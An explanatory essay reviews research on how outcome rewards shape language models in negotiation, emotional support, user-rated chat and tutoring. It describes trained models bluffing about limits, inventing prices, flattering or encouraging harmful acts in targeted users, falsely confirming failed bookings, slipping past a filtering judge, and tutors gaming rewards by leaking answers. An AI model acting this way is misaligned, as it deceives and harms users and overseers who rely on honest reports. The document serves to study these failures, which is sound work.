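Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56, saying this was its maximum. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with a reward of 0.

After training, the buyer opened at $10 and said it was on a tight budget. The seller said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer replied: "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted, and the buyer earned (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79.

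The buyer could have gone $26 higher. Before each message, it writes private reasoning that the seller does not see. This message contradicted the reasoning just before it, which noted that $35 was within the buyer's budget and therefore viable.

It is harder to tell whether the false claim lowered the price. In its private reasoning, the seller gives the buyer's limit and a reasonable profit as reasons to accept. But the seller had already named $30 as its lowest price, so a plain offer of $30 might have worked just as well. (The seller's statement was false too, since its cost was under $24.) Basic GRPO gives the buyer's claim the same credit whether or not it lowered the price.

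The buyer may also have taken part of its approach from its instructions, which illustrate the required format with a sample message in which a buyer pleads a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple. The trained buyer opens the cologne negotiation with the same plea and the same price. Training may have reinforced a line from the prompt, even if the later bargaining went beyond it. The transcript shows that the reward does not penalize the buyer for misstating its limit, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the trained buyer does so.

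### When training favours closing the deal

In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models stop bargaining hard. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 held with itself. They then trained both models with GRPO to negotiate against GPT-4.1 as buyer and seller.

Imitation made the larger model a demanding seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3% in negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 99.0%, but the model's share of the surplus ended at 40.2%, just above the 39.4% it captured before training. In every combination of model, role and opponent, imitation raised the model's share by 15 to 40 percentage points, and reinforcement learning brought it back close to its starting level.

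Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the payoff rule. A deal within the model's limit can earn up to 1 for its share of the surplus, while walking away always earns 0 for this part of the reward. The larger seller's results support this explanation. Even if imitation had raised its share by the full 40 points, to about 79%, a deal rate of 49.3% would have given an average of 0.39. After reinforcement learning, a 99% deal rate and a 40.2% share gave an average of 0.40.

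The smaller buyer fits this explanation less well. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 was 69.8% both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share of the surplus fell from 40.8% to 20.4%, so its average reward from the deal itself halved, from about 0.28 to 0.14. A reward for the deal alone would have worked against the drop in its share.

The points for well-formed commands and consistent offers may be responsible, since a buyer that accepts early has fewer chances to break the format or contradict an earlier refusal. Bergemann and colleagues did not test this, so their result may not be the effect of the outcome reward alone.

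Another flaw in their rule is that a losing deal, one that leaves the model worse off than no deal, earns 0 for surplus, the same as walking away. In negotiations where no price could suit both sides, the smaller seller accepted a losing deal 4.0% of the time before training and 0.5% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned to 4.0% against GPT-4.1 and reached 6.5% against o3-mini, an OpenAI model not used in training. The larger seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so the reward did not produce this mistake in every model.

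Liu and colleagues gave losing deals a negative reward, which made walking away the better choice. In their impossible negotiations, the buyer learned to stop making such deals, and its average reward rose from −0.44 towards 0. The two experiments differ too much for a clean comparison, but an explicit penalty for losing deals is also the first change Bergemann and colleagues propose.

### Conceding where it costs least

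Good negotiators press and concede in the same conversation. Before their training experiment, Bergemann and colleagues compared five existing models in 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3, playing the seller, opened at about three times its minimum price and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller. It closed 95.6% of possible deals and captured 77.0% of the surplus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers but had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%, and the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3%.

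Training can teach a model to be more selective about its concessions. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six bargaining and scheduling games. Their method, SocialRL, uses PPO and rewards only the final result.

In one of the games, CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood, each with a private ranking of the three. The model conceded too much in 17.3% of games before PPO and 13.6% after, compared with 29.4% for a separate model trained only by imitation. Before PPO, the model might ask for all three food packages and drop to one after a single refusal. Afterward, it would insist on at least two and give up whatever it valued least. Its average score rose modestly, from 0.476 to 0.503.

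Imitation made the models of Bergemann and colleagues more demanding but made the camping-game model more accommodating, so its effect depends on the negotiations that a model copies. The outcome reward then corrected the camping-game model's excessive concessions, while the composite reward used by Bergemann and colleagues removed much of the firmness that their models had learned from imitation.

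Hua and colleagues also used the 2017 game of books, hats and balls. Their untrained model sometimes repeated nearly the same proposal until the other side walked away, much as the earlier system had done after training. After PPO training, only 0.5% of games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for the imitation model. Optimising a final score does not always lead to repeated demands, at least when the partner is another language model that walks away in response to them.

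The model learned to press hardest in a game based on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. The buyer has a target price and the seller starts from a listing price. Hua and colleagues report the average offers relative to these prices. The table converts the offers into dollars for an item listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $209.

| Buyer | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Fourth offer |
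|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and PPO | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Most of the drop in the buyer's opening offer came from imitation. PPO lowered the offer further and slowed the concessions that followed. The reward reaches its maximum at the buyer's target price, so buying for less doesn't increase it. An opening offer of $111 can increase the reward only by making a final price near $209 more likely.

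Firm language also became more common. In the Craigslist game, the share of messages with wording such as "firm" or "final offer" rose from 3% before training to 23% after PPO, although another count in the same paper gives 13%. In a game about the terms of a job, the share rose from 2% to 43%. Courteous language remained common, and in the camping game it rose from 16% of messages to 59%, so a trained negotiator can sound friendlier while holding its position more stubbornly.

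In the scheduling game, training improved the model's results but led to fewer agreements. The model negotiates a meeting time for a client who prefers some slots to others. Before training on this game, it scheduled a meeting in 92% of cases, but 63% of all cases scored 0. Afterwards, it scheduled a meeting in 74% of cases, and the share scoring 0 fell to 35%. The "before" figures come from a model already trained on a shopping game, which served as a substitute for the untrained model.

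A reward can also favour quick agreements directly. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, multiplied the final reward by 0.9 for every turn after the first. A deal worth 0.7 in the sixth turn then counts for 0.41, less than the 0.45 for a deal worth 0.5 in the second turn. Pressing for another turn is worthwhile only if it improves the expected deal by more than 11%.

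They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in four rounds of 400 conversations. After each round, a second model learned to predict the discounted final score from the conversation so far and a possible reply. GRPO then rewarded individual replies using this prediction rather than the outcome itself.

The trained model held shorter conversations in all six negotiation games, and its final rewards improved in every game even when Jiang and colleagues left out the discount, so it was not simply giving in to save time. In four of the games, the main change was that the model asked about the other party's priorities and proposed a complete agreement sooner. In one version of the books, hats and balls game, the untrained model and its partner exchanged preferences and proposals, then kept recalculating scores and ended after 11 turns without a deal. The trained model asked what its partner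 wanted and proposed a division worth 8 points to each side, which the partner accepted.

A recruiter and a worker negotiated the salary, weekly holiday, workplace, company and position for a job. The recruiter's first offer included the workplace, company and position the worker wanted, with a salary of 30 on the game's scale. The worker objected only to the salary. The recruiter raised it to 45 and changed nothing else, leaving the weekly holiday at 4 days although the worker had asked for 7. The worker accepted. Jiang and colleagues caution that the models' arithmetic in this exchange was imperfect, but they found that this kind of selective concession became more common overall in this game after training.

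### Firmness, deception and coercion

A model that bargains for a client has reason to be firm. Hua and colleagues argue that the qualities that make an assistant pleasant can make it a poor negotiator, because it may reveal private information and give in at the first sign of resistance. In their shopping game, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages disclosed its spending limit or budget. A human agent who did this would be failing the client. When buying the cologne, the untrained buyer disclosed its true limit and ended up spending all of it.

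Opening low, refusing an offer and keeping a limit private are therefore not faults in themselves. The other party can do the same and is free to leave. An honest refusal is not deceptive even if a model's endless patience gives it an unfair advantage over a tired person. That advantage would be a reason to limit how long the model may press, or to tell people that they are dealing with a model.

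Saying "I can go no higher" with $26 to spare is different, because the statement is false. The best defence is that experienced bargainers expect bluffs about limits and discount them. This defence is weaker when the other party is a member of the public who takes the statement literally. The bluff also wasn't needed to protect the client's limit, since the buyer could have offered $30 and declined to say more.

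Inventing a competing price goes further than bluffing about a private limit, which the other party may expect, because a claim about the market is evidence of what the item is worth. In the Craigslist game, references to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6% after imitation training. The game supplied no such information, so the model must have invented some of these prices, which Hua and colleagues treat as a limitation of their training. The behavior appeared before PPO, so the outcome reward did not introduce it, but the reward also had no term penalizing it.

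Coercion depends more on what the other party can do about a statement than on whether the statement is true. A buyer who threatens to post false reviews leaves the seller worse off than before the conversation, while a buyer who only refuses to pay more does not. None of these studies reports that a trained model made threats, but some of their results are relevant to how such models treat a weaker party.

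Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against a seller instructed to act desperate and beg for a better price. The trained buyer closed 76.6% of these negotiations and earned an average reward of 0.70, while GPT-5.4 closed 89.3% and earned 0.38. The researchers regard the other models' concessions as "artificial empathy", a weakness that costs the client money. This is a fair description if the pleading comes from a company's sales program, but the trained buyer's firmness could be exploitation if the seller is a person who needs cash for rent, and a reward based on price would be the same in either case.

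The program also blocked the simulated seller from selling below its cost, a protection that people lack. The sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' comparison of existing models had no such protection. When o3 was the buyer and no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues do not say whether o3 misled the seller, but its hard bargaining left the seller with losses that were not necessary to represent the client's interests honestly.

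Even a client who cares only about money may not want the model to maximize its reward in a single negotiation. A supplier who discovers that a final offer was not final may trust the next one less, and a buyer caught inventing prices may lose the relationship or face a legal claim. Each training conversation ends with the deal, so the reward doesn't reflect these consequences. A developer can account for some of them by penalizing deception, but would need to distinguish it from honest firmness to avoid penalizing that too.

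Habits from one negotiation can also carry over to another. Hua and colleagues found that training on the Craigslist game raised the model's average score in the shopping game, which it had never practised, from 0.174 to 0.491. This is useful when both tasks call for a tough buyer. The researchers did not test whether the model also became more guarded or insistent in ordinary conversations with people it is supposed to help.

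## Flattery and agreement when a user's rating is the reward

In the negotiations, the final deal determined the reward. When the reward is a user's rating, the model can raise it by helping the user or merely by pleasing them.

### How validation earns credit

Suppose each user describes a business plan with a serious flaw and rates the conversation from 0 to 1 at the end. In its first turn, the model either praises the plan or points out the flaw. Four in five users want the truth, and their ratings average 0.8 after criticism and 0.7 after praise. The rest want encouragement, and their ratings average 0.3 after criticism and 0.9 after praise.

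Across all users, praise averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74, while criticism averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Training therefore favours praise, although most users prefer criticism, because the minority reacts more strongly. A model that can tell the two groups apart can average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 by criticising the first group's plans and praising the second group's. Training then reinforces withholding the warning from the users who don't want to hear it.

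A reward based on whether the business survived its first year might favour criticism for everyone, but users rate the conversation long before then.

Agreement in a later turn can earn credit in the same way. Suppose the model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model withdraws the answer. If users rate the model higher for backing down than for politely defending its answer, training makes backing down more common.

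### Harmful encouragement and false confirmations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Model turns | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
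| Therapy talk | 1 | A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | A user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | 2 | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |

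The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad. In each round, the current model talked to new simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers combined these ratings into one score per conversation. They labelled every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations as good and every reply in the bottom sixteenth as bad, then updated the model and repeated the process.

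This is a delayed reward rather than a pure outcome reward, because each message contributes its own rating. But the method divides credit within a conversation the same way basic GRPO does. The therapy and political conversations have only one turn, so they show what a rating can reinforce but not how earlier turns receive credit.

The action-advice conversations come closest to the mechanism in the business-plan example. After the model's first reply, another language model estimated the probability that the user would take the risky action, and the simulation sampled the user's decision from that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their rating of the model's next reply. The first reply therefore received credit for a later rating it had helped to raise. The model learned to play down the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues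 acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

In the booking conversations, users tended to give a low rating when the model mentioned the error. The trained model often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for instance because of the weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. A false confirmation can earn a high rating if the user gives the rating before discovering that there is no booking.

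Before training, the model behaved almost entirely properly, except in some of the action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and compared it to a temporary loan. The researchers also found a significant increase in harmful behaviour when they trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

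### Learning which users to please

Most people would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice, as the business-plan calculation predicts. It could recognise the 2% from character notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

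The model also learned to use an arbitrary cue. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour preference.

A longer conversation gives the model more chances to detect what a user will reward. When the opening messages contained only subtle cues, the model distinguished susceptible users from others poorly in one turn but easily in two. In another version, the opening messages for both groups came from the same pool, so the model could tell the groups apart only from the rest of the conversation. It wrote harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

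Targeting makes the problem hard to detect. Training on ratings often did not change the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores did not differ from those of the original model. Reading the model's private reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either, because in the examples the researchers examined, the reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

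### Two remedies that sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing general safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve scores on the standard tests, so they could make a harmful model look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried judging with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm score. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

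In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but the judge still passed much of this steering. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned such replies from borderline cases that the judge had passed.

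These results show what ratings can reinforce, but not how often this would happen with real users. The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and simulated users behave differently from people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first reply, while people became only slightly so. The results also provide little evidence about long conversations. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable, and the model did not become much more harmful than in one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

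### An emotion score as the final reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to a pure outcome reward in longer conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to give emotional support to simulated users. Each user has a personality, a background story and a hidden goal. After every reply, the simulator updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and gives a reason for the change.

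The reward for the whole conversation is the user's emotion score when it ends, after at most ten turns, divided by 100. A model that lifts the user's score to 80 and then lets it fall to 50 earns 0.5. The paper's description of the method also includes a reward for each turn, equal to the current emotion score, but its account of the experiments includes only the final reward.

The researchers tried both PPO and GRPO, with and without private reasoning before each reply. PPO with reasoning worked best. On 100 new scenarios, it raised the average final emotion score from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut the share of conversations that ended below 10 from 76% to 9%. The model's score in everyday chat also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1. It lost little elsewhere. Its score on a mathematics test, for example, fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

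The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the main result shows that the trained model became better at improving the mood of these simulated users. In a separate assessment, a language-model judge also found gains in five conversational skills, including understanding the user's main concern and suggesting practical steps.

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the kinds of support in each reply. After training, praise was markedly more common, and deep empathy, which includes recognising feelings that the user has only hinted at, was more than eight times as frequent in the best run. Advice remained rare. Before training it lowered the emotion score by about four points, and afterwards it tended to raise it. On a separate scale from −5 (problem solving) to +5 (empathy), the model moved from the problem-solving side to +4.08.

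Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift to genuine empathy. The additional praise may not be flattery, but an improvement in users' mood doesn't prove that it was sincere or deserved. They did not measure whether users had earned the praise, or whether the model agreed with false or unfair claims.

The simulated users' goals support both readings. In 57 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted sincere praise for something specific they had done, and in 66 the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault. In those 66, agreement could raise the reward whether or not the user was blameless. But in another 132, the user wanted a critical analysis of the problem or help reflecting on their own part in it, and in 58 the user wanted useful advice. A model that only praised people would not give these users what they wanted.

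The model might lose little reward for missing the user's goal, because the standard simulated user could respond well to general encouragement that did not address it. The researchers also built a stricter user who required the model to address the goal. This user responded positively to 33.1% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. When the best model talked to the stricter users, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, so part of its success depended on the standard users being lenient. It still did better than a model trained on the stricter users, which scored 44.7 with them.

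Settling the question would require a test that separates sycophancy from empathy, as *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, does. In one experiment, three recent assistants gave sycophantic responses in 38% to 72% of scenarios, and each assistant's rate hardly changed when a different model played the user. The experiment tested finished products, so it does not show what caused the behaviour.

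### Ratings from real users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

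OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial that tracked thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage. User ratings that reward agreeableness in training are a poor check on it afterwards, because people who enjoy it will rate it highly both times.

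In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions develop over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The OpenAI episode shows that user ratings can be part of a serious failure in a deployed product, but it does not isolate the effect of assigning credit across turns. OpenAI describes training on scores for individual responses and does not say whether a thumbs-up also reinforced the assistant's earlier messages in the conversation. It also did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

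Another project shows more directly how a rating can credit the wrong turn. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to write replies that users were likely to give a "love" reaction. In the most strongly optimised version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users had tended to give the reaction when leaving, so the model that predicted reactions learned to associate them with goodbyes.

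That mistake came from a learned prediction of how users would rate single replies. Rewarding whole conversations with users' actual ratings would have avoided it on average, but would still reinforce flattery that users do enjoy.

### When preference training increases agreement

A chatbot usually learns to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It often then goes through preference training, where it learns from people's or models' choices between two answers. Researchers have long suspected that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived when preference training would make sycophancy worse.

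Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects it. Training increases the reward but includes a KL penalty. Let β be 1 divided by the weight of that penalty, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a small β, the probability of agreeing changes by about

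β · p · (1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward for replies that agree with the user and r₀ the average for replies that correct the user. If p is 0.3, agreement always earns 0.2 more than correction and β is 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 34%. If β is 5, it rises to about 54%, a change too large for the approximation to be accurate. If correction earned more, agreement would fall. With strong optimisation, however, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement rise even when correction earns more on average.

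In the derivation, the reply is the model's last decision, even when the prompt contains earlier turns. For a reply in the middle of a conversation, the policy gradient gives a similar condition for small updates, with r₁ and r₀ replaced by the average final rating after each kind of reply.

In preference training, the rewards come from a model trained on people's comparisons of replies. The difference between two replies' rewards is usually set equal to the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Agreement can therefore earn a lower average reward than correction even if people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, because the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine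 mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured the difference with publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The correcting replies had the higher average reward for most prompts, but the agreeing replies did for roughly 30–40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

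The researchers also had a model write several replies and keep the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic where the average reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. They did not train the model in this test or follow the effects through a longer conversation.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the numerical example, a penalty of 0.2 would hold agreement at 30%. They have not tested this in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

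### How much was there before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training begins. They tested versions of three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, saved after each training stage. Two of their three benchmarks use single-turn prompts to measure agreement with a user's opinions and excessive support for a user's self-image. The third, SycEval, is a multi-turn test in which the model answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then disputes the answer with increasingly elaborate arguments.

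Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The multi-turn benchmark gives it even less of the blame. These are the rates at which the models gave up a correct answer:

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
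|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The first column covers models trained only to predict text. It is less reliable than the others because some of these models' answers were malformed. Preference training reduced the rate in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third.

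OLMo 3 had a larger increase after preference training ended. During its final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the increase suggests that agreement can become more common even when the reward does not come from users' approval.

The researchers also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training examples produced it. In each family, the four datasets that produced it most strongly all came from SFT, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in all three families, the pattern was stronger in the preference data's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. That is consistent with the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe,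 even if its effect on these models was small.

The finding does not rule out preference training as a cause. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data after going through preference training themselves, so a model trained on that data may have copied habits that began with people's preferences.

### Agreeing at once and backing down later

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the dispute by separating two behaviours. A model can defer to a claim that comes with the question, or it can give an answer and then abandon it when the user objects. They used multiple-choice questions to test both behaviours in 13 model versions from five families. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

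Every model trained only to predict text already deferred within a single turn. These models gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger, and later training mostly kept that order.

Backing down in a second turn followed a different pattern. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the models without further training mostly kept their correct answers. Every model that had gone through later training stages gave up its answer more often than its counterpart without that training, even when the two had been equally sure. The final versions abandoned more than half of the answers they had little confidence in, and still abandoned between 6% and 52% of the answers they were most confident in.

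Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When the user included "I think the answer is B" with the question and B was wrong, the models with later training chose B in 12–52% of the cases where they would otherwise have been right. When the user sent the same sentence in reply to their answer, they switched to B in 61–100%. Single-turn tests can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model abandons a correct answer in conversation.

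The two late-2026 studies had different results for models trained only to predict text. Yang and colleagues found that these models abandoned most of their correct answers, while Yao and colleagues found that they usually kept them. The results may reflect different kinds of pressure, since the user in SycEval supplies arguments and citations, whereas the user in Yao and colleagues' study objects without giving reasons. The scoring also differed. Yao and colleagues read the model's choice of letter directly, while Yang and colleagues had another model judge free text.

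The two studies agree more closely on preference training in multi-turn conversations. In both, Tülu 3 backed down less after preference training, while OLMo models backed down more (OLMo 3 in one study and OLMo 2 in the other). The effect apparently depends on the data and the training recipe, and other studies link the behaviour to different training stages. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which it grew mainly during preference training.

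None of these experiments trained a model on ratings of whole conversations, so they cannot show how much such ratings would add, but they are relevant to how a model behaves when that training starts. If a model backs down every time a user objects, even users who value honesty never get a chance to reward it for standing firm. A model that starts out well behaved can also become harmful. The one that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage drug use and theft within a few rounds.

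## Giving away answers and misleading people to reach the scored result

A model rewarded for a student's test mark or a measured change of opinion can get a good result in ways nobody wanted. A tutor can raise the mark by giving away the answer, and a political chatbot can change someone's mind with false claims. This can happen even though these results may seem safer to reward than a user's rating, because they don't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the conversation.

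### A tutor rewarded for the student's next answer

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student was a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which solved about a quarter of the problems without help. After a lesson of at most 16 messages, the student attempted the same problem eight times with the whole conversation in its context. The solve rate is the share of these attempts that were correct.

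Another language model judged each finished lesson, checking twice whether the tutor had given too much away and twice whether its style was suitable. A lesson had to pass all four checks. The reward was

solve rate − λ × (1 if the lesson failed a check, otherwise 0)

The penalty weight λ sets how much bad teaching lowers the reward. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and the reward is the student's success plus small terms for correct formatting and for ending the lesson before the limit. The researchers used GRPO with eight lessons per problem and gave every tutor message in a lesson the same advantage.

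They tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different model judging whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Lessons with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

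Without a teaching penalty (λ = 0), training tripled both the student's improvement and the rate at which the tutor leaked answers. Training with this reward led the tutor to reveal answers even though its instructions explicitly prohibited it. In one lesson, the tutor solved an entire equation in its first message, including the final sum.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty often stated solutions outright or used fragments such as "2+3=?". A fragment like this is a less obvious leak because it looks like a question, but the tutor has already decided which numbers to add and why, leaving the student only the arithmetic.

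### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the student solves a problem in 90% of attempts after the tutor gives the answer and in 60% after good hints. At λ = 0, giving the answer earns 0.3 more. If the judge rejects 80% of the lessons that give the answer and wrongly rejects 10% of the lessons that use hints, the expected penalty is 0.7λ larger for giving the answer. Hints then earn more only if λ is above 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

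On a harder problem, hints might raise the solve rate to only 10%. Giving the answer then earns 0.8 more before the penalty, so λ must exceed 1.14. A moderate penalty can stop the tutor from giving away answers to easy problems while still rewarding it for giving away answers to hard ones. This may be why leakage was lowest at the highest penalty, since hard problems were common in the training data. The trend isn't smooth, however. The tutor trained at λ = 1.25 leaked less than the one at λ = 1.0 and also helped the student more, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance.

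The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which a rejected lesson received a reward of −1 regardless of the student's success. Leakage was 5.3%, and the student's solve rate rose by 12.6 points. When they removed the student's success from the reward altogether, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

One published lesson shows why the student's result still matters. A student meant to press the square key on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer was 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained at λ = 0.75 led the student to 81, told the student that this was the answer, asked for the answer, and then praised the student for working it out alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as good guidance. The judge's instructions covered leakage and style but did not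 list a wrong answer as a reason to reject a lesson. The solve rate was the only part of the reward that could penalise the mistake.

### Testing the student on another problem

In the 2025 study, a sentence that gave the answer was still in the student's context during the test. The student could copy it, so a higher solve rate didn't show that it had learned anything. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test in two ways.

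They tested the student on a different problem that could be solved the same way. For example, a lesson might cover the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the test might use 34,034, where the sum is 50. During the test, they also replaced each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student could see only its own messages. It could follow the steps again if it had written out how to find the factors, but a message like "So it's 53" would be of little use.

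The score is the normalized learning gain, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

The student solved the problem about 34,034 in 3 of 16 attempts before any lesson. If it solved 8 of 16 afterwards, the gain would be (0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.38. If the student did worse after the lesson, the score was the drop in its solve rate.

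This test makes copying the final answer useless, but a student can still copy the method. During development, the researchers saw tutors give an answer and ask the student to repeat it, which moved the tutor's words into the student's own notes. They call this "answer-echo laundering". They also saw tutors send messages with no content and receive credit for progress the student made by itself.

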